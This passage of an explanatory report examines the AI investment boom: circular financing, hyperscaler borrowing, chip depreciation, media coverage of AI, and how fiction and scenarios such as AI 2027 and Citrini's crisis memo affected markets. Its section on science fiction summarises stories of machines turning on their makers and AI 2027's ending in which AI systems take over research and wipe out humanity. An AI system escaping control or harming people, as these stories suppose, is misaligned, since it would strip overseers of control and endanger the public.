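The IMF calls the main danger "wrong-way risk". In a circular deal, a supplier can lose both sales and the value of its investment at once, whereas an investor would ordinarily hope for gains on one holding to offset losses on another. If a developer runs short of customers, it cancels orders just as the supplier's stake in it loses value. If the developer has also borrowed, its lenders lose at the same time. The falls at Oracle and CoreWeave on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, roughly fit this pattern.

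In April 2026 the IMF noted the growing reliance on circular financing but judged its effect on financial stability modest at the time. Six months later, it named a fall in AI-related shares and debt as one of the three main risks to financial markets, along with government bond yields and cyberattacks. The review doesn't establish that any of the 14 deals is unsound. Whether a deal is sound depends on how much the recipient's customers will pay, which can't be worked out from the totals.

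### From cash to borrowed money

According to the Bank of England, AI companies turned to outside money in 2025, when the investment they needed first exceeded what their own cash flow could cover. In December 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028. By July 2026, they had raised that forecast to more than $1 trillion.

Companies can raise some of this money by selling shares, as Alphabet did in the second quarter of 2026 for just under $85 billion. Shareholders have no right to get their money back on a fixed date, so a company that disappoints them can carry on. Lenders do have that right, and a borrower that can't pay may have to sell assets or close.

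Hyperscalers had few bonds outstanding when the borrowing began. At the end of 2025 they accounted for only 3% of outstanding dollar bonds from American borrowers with sound credit ratings, but they issued more than 15% of the new ones in the first four months or so of 2026. The IMF puts their share of such issuance worldwide at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, while the Bank of England puts it at 8%. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank, counting a wider range of borrowers, put AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion by 1 October.

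Most hyperscalers have low debts for their size and credit ratings of AA− or better, so lenders have reasons to trust them. The boom has also helped weaker companies borrow. AI companies accounted for 41% of new American high-yield borrowing in the first half of 2026, excluding loans that replaced old ones. High-yield bonds come from companies with poor credit ratings, which have to pay more interest. Specialist data centre operators tend to have more debt and less profit than hyperscalers, so they are less able to withstand a bad year.

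Investors were uneasy about Oracle's debts even earlier. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on 24 September 2025, and its shares fell 5.6% the next day. By early January they had fallen 37%, though other news about the company could explain much of that.

AI companies also use private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI investment accounted for 9% of private credit in 2024 and 34% in 2025. These loans rarely change hands, so their value is hard to judge. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reported that Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and other large managers had limited withdrawals from their private credit funds. The limits matter to AI companies that hope to borrow from these funds, but they are not evidence that AI loans had gone bad,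 because investors were worried about borrowers in general.

### Debt outside the company's accounts

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt in a hyperscaler's accounts because it is done by a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own a particular project. The vehicle borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler, whose rent repays the lenders. The hyperscaler can build more without showing the whole loan as its own, and the lenders get a claim on a specific building and lease.

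Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is one of the largest examples. Under a $27 billion deal in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Meta agreed to lease the site for an initial four years, with options to extend. It can leave early, but it guaranteed to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it does so and the site has lost too much value.

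Contracts like this make it hard to say how much a company owes. The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt already issued. The total is more than five times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. It is not a forecast of losses, because some of it is future spending the companies have already promised, and they would pay on many of the guarantees only if something went wrong.

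In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it was making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. A hyperscaler might invest in a developer, lease a building from a vehicle that depends on that developer's business, and guarantee the vehicle's debts. An insurer might own the hyperscaler's bonds and have money in a private credit fund that lent to the vehicle. These investments can look like separate risks, but they all depend on the same customers paying for AI.

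In July, Bank staff had tested a severe scenario in which disappointment over AI cut American share prices by 45% over six quarters and raised companies' borrowing costs relative to governments' by 3.5 percentage points. Britain's output fell by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario. Higher borrowing costs caused about half of that fall and lower share prices about 36%, so companies that had nothing to do with AI were affected largely through the cost of their loans.

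British banks had already withstood harsher scenarios in the Bank's stress tests. In November the Bank still considered the British financial system resilient, and the autumn's falls in AI shares had not spread far into other markets. But it found that lenders were charging weaker AI borrowers more. Careful lenders would do this, but it also makes it harder for those borrowers to finish the projects they have started.

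### How long does an AI chip last?

Lenders also have to consider how long the assets behind a loan will keep their value. AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years. Most of it has paid for buildings, which last longer than chips but can become outdated if they can't support the latest equipment. JP Morgan estimates that companies may need more than $2 trillion over the next five years for chips alone. A company that took out a ten-year loan for chips that earn money for only five years would still be making payments after the chips stopped bringing in money.

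The same uncertainty affects reported profit. A company spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, the number of years it is assumed to last, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. For example, a company might buy $60 billion of chips that earn $25 billion a year after running costs and have no resale value. If it assumes a three-year life, depreciation is $20 billion a year, which leaves $5 billion, while a six-year life halves the charge to $10 billion and leaves $15 billion.

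| Profit, in $ billion | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–6, if the chips still earn | Six-year total, if the chips still earn | Total if they earn nothing after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life | 5 | 25 | 90 | 15 |
| Six-year life | 15 | 15 | 90 | 15 |

The longer assumption triples reported profit in each of the first three years but doesn't change the eventual total. If the chips stop earning after three years, the company that assumed six has reported $45 billion of profit and must then write off $30 billion. The coming write-off is easy to miss when a company keeps buying more chips. If it bought another $60 billion of chips in both the second and the third year, the gap in annual profit between the two methods would grow from $10 billion in the first year to $30 billion in the third.

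In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, called the extension of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Steve Cooper (2026) notes in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that hyperscalers had extended their assumed server lives from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure for most servers and network equipment to five and a half.

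Cooper doesn't think this amounts to fraud. Useful life means how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so companies with different plans can assign different lives to the same machine. A company that expects to replace its servers after three years should also deduct their expected resale value, which reduces the yearly charge. Managers who choose too long a life have to explain the resulting losses later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of extra depreciation and related charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. These are good arguments against assuming dishonesty, though later losses are less of a deterrent to an executive who leaves before they appear.

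He is more concerned about the accounting rules. International rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, but American rules do not. Suppose a company builds a $100 million installation in which $60 million of equipment lasts five years and the other $40 million lasts twenty. If it depreciates the parts separately, the charge is $14 million a year for the first five years. If it treats them as a single asset with an average life of 11 years, the charge is about $9 million. This raises the profits it reports in those early years, even if it has honestly estimated how long each part will last.

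The companies reply to Burry that older chips still earn money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The physical evidence supports him. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud business was still renting out one Nvidia chip nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft retired another after eight. The widely repeated claim that 9% of AI chips fail each year comes from a misreading of interruptions during one of Meta's training runs, most of which a restart could fix. At an American research centre, operators replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip a year and 0.82% of a newer type. These figures rest on only six replacements, but they would have to be far too low to be consistent with a three-year physical life.

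Counting from launch dates does make the chips seem to last longer than they do. Cloud companies keep buying a chip after its launch, so one bought two years after launch and retired nine years after launch lasted seven years. Zeoli also argues that chips earn most of their money early, before faster ones arrive, and that equal yearly charges therefore overstate early profit even if six years is the right life. Suppose the $60 billion of chips earned $40 billion in the first year and less each year after that, down to $5 billion in the sixth. With a charge of $10 billion a year, the company would report a $30 billion profit in the first year and a $5 billion loss in the sixth.

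An old chip that still runs may also have been a poor investment. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates whether a company spreads the cost of its chips properly from whether the chips earn more than the same money could have earned elsewhere. In the table, chips that stop earning after three years still produce a total profit of $15 billion. But for investors who require a return of 12% a year, three payments of $25 billion are worth almost exactly $60 billion today, so by their standard the company has only broken even, whatever useful life it chooses for the chips in its accounts.

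Rents for older chips are the best outside evidence of what the chips are worth, but a shortage of computing power has been keeping those rents up. The Bank of England considers the evidence on chip life mixed, because demand for older chips supports a long life while rapid improvements in newer ones could shorten it. If data centre capacity exceeds demand, owners will have most reason to switch off the chips that use the most electricity for each unit of work, which are usually the oldest. A six-year estimate of chip life could then be too long, even for chips that still work.

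## Does the press inflate expectations of AI?

Most people hear what founders and executives say about AI through the news. Studies of AI coverage show that companies supply many of the stories and much of the comment, and that articles relying on company sources are usually favourable. But coverage has become more critical since ChatGPT's release, and a detailed study of the press during the dotcom boom attributes very little of the rise in internet shares to media coverage.

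### How companies get their claims into the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned a company's product, announcement or initiative, and a third of the sources came from industry. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* notes that the industry sources were mostly chief executives and other senior managers. They outnumbered academics by nearly two to one and government sources by six to one. The products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation, and reporters seldom asked whether AI was the best way to solve a given problem.

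An article about a product launch can still be critical, so the 60% shows who sets the news agenda but not how favourable the coverage is. Other research suggests that it is often favourable. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Canadian researchers who found that the press there treated AI more as business news than as science and rarely quoted critics. It also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an emphasis on economics.

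One reason is that announcements are easy to report. A press release gives a newsroom a dated event, quotations and often a picture. Companies don't send out press releases when a product fails to save customers money, so reporters have to discover that story themselves by finding users and checking their figures. Brennen pointed out that newsrooms had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting as AI became a public issue. A general reporter on a deadline is less able than a specialist to judge a technical claim and more likely to repeat it.

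Executives also know things reporters want to find out, such as when the next model is coming, so a reporter who hopes for another interview has a reason not to antagonise them. It is hard to measure how often this softens a story, but executives get a lot of space. In *Perceptions of AI*, a study for CARMA, which measures media coverage for public relations departments, Sanchis (2026) found that chief executives made up 30% of commentators on AI in the first half of 2026, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. Coverage that featured chief executives was also the most positive.

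*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines how the tone of AI coverage varies with the choice of sources. The study covered 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. It recorded whether each article stressed benefits or costs, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake.

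| Who the article quotes | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of sources probably does not account for the whole gap. The subject of an article influences both its sources and its tone, since a reporter writing about a new medical scanner will talk to its inventors, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will talk to lawyers and campaigners. Reporters can also add criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*.

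Editors can also mislead readers by leaving things out. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) examined 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and found few about companies that made little or no use of it. Yet 58% of Danish companies were not using AI that year, according to the European Union figures they cite. Even if every article is accurate, readers may conclude that AI is spreading faster than it is.

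### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

The three American newspapers used little of the language that people associate with hype. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, though disappointment was more common than grand promises. The promises usually took up only a sentence or two and were linked to companies with a stake in the product. "Artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used the term tended to criticise it as unrealistic.

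The newspapers were more hopeful about the future. About 41% of the articles compared the future with the present, and the vast majority of those predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects. Such optimism can support a high valuation even when reporters are frank about a product's current faults.

News coverage of AI increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, and a larger share of it mentioned danger. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published by 18 free English-language news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes to find references to danger in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one such reference rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

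Longer discussions of AI could explain part of that rise. The average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, so it had more chances to include a word such as "risk" or "warn". But references to danger also grew as a share of everything the software labelled, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was helping to prevent harm, or the writer was neutral.

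As these warnings became more common, so did other articles about AI. In the same sample, the number of articles with no reference to danger rose from about 82 a month to about 465.

The tone of AI coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% of those from China, India and the Middle East. In 4,000 articles on other subjects, the figures were about 41% for North America and 15–25% elsewhere. Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution in North American coverage of AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

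Piper and Pearman may be right, but their comparison articles are a poor sample of ordinary news. The articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", which picked up passing mentions of AI and references to Air India. They also asked the models how each story portrayed AI, which is an odd question to ask about an article on something else. The finding that AI coverage is more negative in North America than elsewhere doesn't depend on this comparison.

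Even in North America, the negative articles were concentrated in certain subjects. Coverage of AI was most negative when it concerned politics, and also tended to be negative when it concerned media, entertainment or law. It was generally more positive about healthcare, retail, finance and semiconductors.

Piper and Pearman's sample of articles ends in September 2024, and more recent evidence is less thorough. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines. Vestergaard and her colleagues judged the headlines and subheadings of Danish articles. Sanchis used 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets worldwide, along with CARMA's figures for the previous year.

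| Coverage of AI | Positive | Neutral or balanced | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 (*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*) | 18% | 77% | 5% |
| Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 (Vestergaard and colleagues) | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| International coverage, 2025 (Sanchis) | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| International coverage, first half of 2026 (Sanchis) | 47% | 25% | 28% |

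Positive coverage outweighs negative coverage in every row, but the three sources use methods too different for their results to be compared. A neutral headline can also raise expectations, for example by reporting a record order for chips.

The two international rows are easier to compare, and negative coverage more than doubled between them. Sanchis links the change to stories about lawsuits, misinformation, job losses and the military use of AI. A different mix of countries may also have contributed, because CARMA covered 37 markets in 2025 and 45 in 2026. Chip shares still rallied until early June 2026, so more critical coverage evidently did not deter investors immediately.

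### Does coverage move investment?

If the press helped to inflate the dotcom bubble, internet companies should have received more positive coverage than other companies, and the difference should help to explain their higher returns. Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, comparing 458 internet companies that had gone public with 458 matching companies from other industries. They read all 171,488 news items about these companies from 1996 to 2000 and classified each as good, neutral or bad.

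The press was more positive about the internet companies while their shares were soaring and more negative during the crash, but this explained little of the movement in prices. Between 1 January 1997 and the market's peak on 24 March 2000, the return on internet shares exceeded the return on the non-internet shares by 1,646 percentage points. News coverage could account for only 2.9% of that difference, or about 48 points.

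A gain of 48 points in just over three years would ordinarily be substantial, but it leaves almost 1,600 points unexplained. The press itself may have contributed less than 48 points. Favorable stories often report real events, such as a large contract, that would have raised the share price anyway, and reporters may have become more enthusiastic because prices were rising.

However, counting news about particular companies could miss the effect of more general stories. Articles claiming that the internet would transform shopping might have lifted every internet share without naming most of the companies. The 2.9% is therefore good evidence that flattering company news did not drive the bubble, but weaker evidence about the influence of enthusiasm for the internet as a whole.

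The amount of coverage may matter even when its tone does not. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* studies American companies in the period before they first sell shares to the public, when strict rules limit what they can say and the press has little new information to report. Companies that received more coverage in this period later had higher long-term values, more easily traded shares and more institutional investors, probably because investors can only buy shares they have heard of. This is compatible with the dotcom study, because attention could help some new companies more than others without explaining why a whole industry's shares soared.

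In the AI boom, the press probably has more influence on small investors than on the companies doing most of the spending. Hyperscalers can see their own orders and how much computing their customers use, so they have little need to learn about demand from the press. The public also doesn't believe everything it reads. Sanchis reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries in which nearly six in ten thought that companies exaggerated their use of AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted sources of information about it.

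### Do warnings also advertise AI?

Some critics argue that alarming coverage also helps AI companies. A chief executive who warns that AI could endanger humanity implies that the company's product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. Nielsen cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who uses the term "AI panic" for journalism that dwells on possible extinction and draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and the use of energy and water.

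João Magalhães and Rik Smit found something similar in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers published between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, and treated its impact as unavoidable even though its course was uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies. If investors believe that AI will inevitably transform the economy, they only have to decide which companies to back.

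The argument works only if the warnings make the technology sound powerful, and many do not. In the sentences that Ryazanov and his colleagues had people read, vague threats from AI accounted for between two-fifths and half of the increase in portrayals of AI as a source of danger. Much of the rest came from specific abuses such as fraud, which do little to sell a product. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that online news from six countries gave most attention to social, economic and environmental risks. Complaints about a data centre's electricity use do not make the models it runs sound powerful, and they can cost investors money if they lead to limits on building, like those that American voters backed in November.

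Warnings about jobs fit the argument better. An article predicting that AI will replace office workers is alarming to the workers, but employers can see in it a chance to save on wages. The study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang suggests that investors were willing to pay for that prospect, whether or not they got the idea from the news.

Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned about safety, but CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* put its share of coverage of AI companies in 2025 at only 4%, compared with 22% for OpenAI. This is some evidence that warnings about AI are not good advertising in themselves. Anthropic's share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026, which Sanchis attributes to its disputes with the American government over export controls and the military use of AI. Those disputes gave reporters events to cover, as a product launch does. The extra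 attention may have helped Anthropic when it sold shares in November, but by then it also had large revenues to show investors.

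## What does science-fiction imagery do to investment?

News articles about AI often carry a picture of a glowing blue brain or a humanoid robot, and many mention *The Terminator*. There is very little direct evidence that such images help to inflate share prices. "Science fiction" here covers pictures, plots and forecasts written as stories. Pictures set a mood but contain no claims. Plots, such as machines turning on their makers, suggest what might happen but not when. Forecasts written as stories can include specific companies, dates and sums of money, which gives investors something to act on. Some investors apparently did act on them in February 2026.

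### Why AI is usually blue

Most pictures of AI in the news are cheap, generic illustrations called microstock images. Mostly anonymous freelancers upload them to libraries such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where an editor in a hurry searches for "AI" and chooses from the first results. Freelancers earn money only when a picture sells, so they imitate what already sells and attach keywords that suit the library's sorting software. Search engines reinforce this repetition because they favour large news sites that use the same libraries and tend to keep the same pictures at the top.

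The researchers Alberto Romele and Marta Severo describe this as an algorithmic loop, and image generators may now be closing it. Given the prompt "Artificial Intelligence", OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced pictures almost identical to those at the top of the search results. It was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, and later generators will be trained on pictures that include its output. The loop can continue without anyone intending to promote AI, because freelancers want sales and editors need pictures before their deadlines.

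Critics object mainly that pictures such as a glowing brain leave out the data centres, electricity and people who label training data, which are costs that an investor ought to know about. But researchers have mostly interpreted the pictures and traced how they circulate, without measuring whether people who see them buy shares. A randomised experiment could test this by giving investors the same company report with either a robot or a server hall on the cover and comparing what they would pay for the shares.

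### Machines that save or destroy us

Stories about artificial beings turning on their makers are older than computers. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, starts with Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up against their masters. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, machines again escape control and threaten their makers. Goode notes that some journalists use Skynet, the AI system in *The Terminator*, as shorthand for the dangers of AI, while others use it to mock people who worry about those dangers.

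Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They want machines to satisfy their desires but worry that people will then stop needing one another. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will rise up against them.

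The fears seem to come to mind more readily. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what people can picture, as distinct from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what would probably happen.

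Students described the bad futures easily, often by naming a film. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, and mostly involved household chores and smart homes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But most thought the films were exaggerated and that anything like them was 100 to 200 years away. Students in the later group relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT.

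The students were a small group from one city, and nobody asked them about money. Still, the results make it harder to argue that films encourage people to buy AI shares. The students vividly pictured frightening, remote futures but thought only modest conveniences were achievable, so someone who learned about AI just from films would have more reason to fear it than to invest in it.

### A goal that nobody can be shown to have missed

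*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence is a fiction, even though it doesn't require robots. In *Sociotechnical Fictions*, he developed the term "sociotechnical fiction" for an imagined thing that engineers, companies and investors treat as though it were on its way to existing. People rarely recognise it as fiction, as they would a film, because it reaches them through technical documents, prototypes and business plans. His examples include the metaverse and Theranos.

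He argues that vagueness protects the promise of AGI. Most papers on AGI do not define "general", and the predicted dates vary widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 or much later. If a new model disappoints, its makers can say that AGI means something more ambitious and will take longer. Because nobody can show that the promise has failed, they can always make a case for another round of funding. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", to distinguish it from the short bursts of excitement that follow a product launch. His main example is OpenAI's agreement in April 2025 to raise up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as an explicit aim.

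His evidence consists of public statements by the industry's leaders. These can show how the promise of AGI might support open-ended funding, but not how much money it has brought in. OpenAI also had a hugely popular product in April 2025, and he does not try to separate its appeal to investors from that of AGI. He treats AGI as technically infeasible, but the researchers he cites disagree about this. Some think that current methods can never produce it, and others think that language models have already achieved it.

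Some of the promises are also easier to check than he suggests. Legg's date is now two years away. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit, which is easy to verify, though profit is an odd measure of intelligence.

People who take AGI seriously also reply that progress doesn't depend on an agreed definition. Researchers can measure how many kinds of task a model performs, how long those tasks would take a person and how often the model succeeds, and by these measures AI has become more broadly capable very quickly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the term is empty, but it doesn't settle whether $300 billion was a fair price for OpenAI.

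### Forecasts told as stories

Some forecasters have moved from vague claims to specific predictions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research. In one of its two endings, the systems wipe out humanity. The story reads like a thriller, but it contains dozens of predictions that anyone can check.

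The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years away would take about three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same forecasters, raised the estimate to 70–90%. Outside assessments have also been fairly favorable. Of the 53 predictions in *AI 2027 Tracker*, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. The other 22 were only emerging or not yet testable. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

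The 65% is an average of very different things. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The plot depends on the boost that AI gives to AI research, which the forecasters themselves estimated at only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. AI developers' revenue, which bears most directly on the value of their shares, was at 80% of the prediction.

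Writing a forecast as a story also means choosing one date from a range. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that in early 2026 one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought AI had about an even chance of fully automating coding by 2029, while his colleague Eli Lifland put the date for even odds in the early 2030s. An investor who read the title *AI 2027* as a deadline would have expected faster progress than either forecaster did.

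It is probably impossible to tell whether *AI 2027* moved any share prices, because it came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced tariffs that caused stock markets to fall sharply around the world.

### The Citrini scenario

A story published ten months later had a more visible effect. Citrini Research, which sells investment research by subscription, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. In the story, AI works so well that companies replace office workers with it. Those workers then spend less, which hurts the companies that sell to them, and these companies cut more staff and buy more AI. AI shopping assistants also compare every delivery app and find ways around card fees, which hurts DoorDash and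 American Express. Citrini and its co-writer, Alap Shah, presented the story as "a scenario, not a prediction".

Share prices fell the next day. The figures below come mainly from Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles*.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February 2026 | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% | New American tariffs, fears about AI |
| Seven very large technology companies | 1.5% | The same, plus doubts about their spending on AI |
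| A fund of software companies | 4.8% | The scenario, and existing fears about AI coding tools |
| DoorDash and American Express | More than 6.5% each | The scenario, which names both |
| IBM | 13% | An Anthropic announcement about COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM computers |

Commentators disagreed about how much of the selling to blame on Citrini's scenario. The columnist DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, considered it the primary reason. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* also pointed to Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

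"Partly" seems right. DoorDash and American Express fell at least 5.5 percentage points more than the market, and a tax on imports seems unlikely to do unusual damage to a food-delivery app. But investors were already nervous. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer comparing the moment to the eve of the Covid pandemic had drawn 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Traders had been selling shares in one industry after another that AI might threaten, so Citrini may have suggested what to sell next without changing many minds about AI.

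The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal, described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier. Replacing office workers on such a scale would also require far more computing power, and that demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

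Citadel's main objection is that the money cut from wages goes to others who can spend or invest it. In one of Citrini's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The workers have lost $30 million, but the AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and the company has another $15 million to invest or pay out. Total demand collapses only if the suppliers and shareholders leave most of that money idle.

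This argument is strong against an endless downward spiral but weaker against a milder version of the story, because shareholders tend to spend less of an extra dollar than employees do. Lichtenberg also reports the analyst Paul Kedrosky's comparison with "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated.

Citrini has a commercial interest in memorable stories, but it has also described their limits. In *State of the Themes* (2026), published in November, it told subscribers that the market's favourite stories used to be about cheap companies with proven businesses, but were now about "speculative and unprofitable companies" that depend on the size of a market in 2030.

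*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, published from 2016 to 2025, by type of risk. It then tests whether shares that are more sensitive to news about each type earn different returns. Of the four types that produced a usable measure, only misinformation had a reliable effect. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the shares most sensitive to news about misinformation earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive.

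Even that result has little to do with fear of machines. The peaks in "misinformation" news came mostly from laws and policies such as the European Union's AI Act, so Shen thinks investors cared about how clear the rules were. News about job losses and environmental harm had no reliable effect. The category closest to a machine uprising, failures of AI systems, did not yield a usable measure. Shen compares shares with one another, so the method could miss a story that moved the whole market. Still, the study offers little support for the idea that investors routinely respond to science-fiction fears.

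### Criti-hype

Some critics may help to sell the technology they attack. The American technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts without checking them and turns them into warnings. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, relates the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks Meta for selling investors the idea that it has a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things. A campaigner who warns that Meta really can control minds is repeating the company's sales pitch, and investors may find it more convincing from an opponent.

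Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to a summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that researchers who say they care about harm often study fashionable technologies that few people use yet, instead of ones already hurting people. That complaint is much weaker now that people use AI every day. Belsunces Gonçalves makes a related criticism of warnings about human extinction, which he thinks make AI companies look like the natural guardians of a dangerous technology.

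People who believe the risks are real reply that a claim can be true even if it helps companies sell AI. Many of them also demand measures that would cost AI companies a great deal. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough and that the work should stop altogether. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like science fiction.

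Vinsel's charge is more useful against particular arguments than against warnings in general, because it depends on whether the critic has tested the seller's claim. The *AI 2027* forecasters have at least published their errors. The charge fits Citrini's scenario better, since Citrini assumes very rapid progress and asks only who would suffer. A reader who believed the whole story had a reason to buy shares in AI suppliers, because in it Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue while the rest of the economy sinks. But the story was poor advertising for AI, at least at first, since the largest technology companies fell by more than the S&P 500 on the day it spread through the market.

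## Why do companies keep spending when they fear overbuilding?

Executives who approve AI spending have openly admitted that they may be building too much. They keep spending because they think building too little would be worse, and how much worse depends largely on what their rivals do. Claims that AI will give someone a decisive lead therefore matter even to executives who doubt the spending will earn a return, because such claims make coming second look worse.

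### What the executives have said

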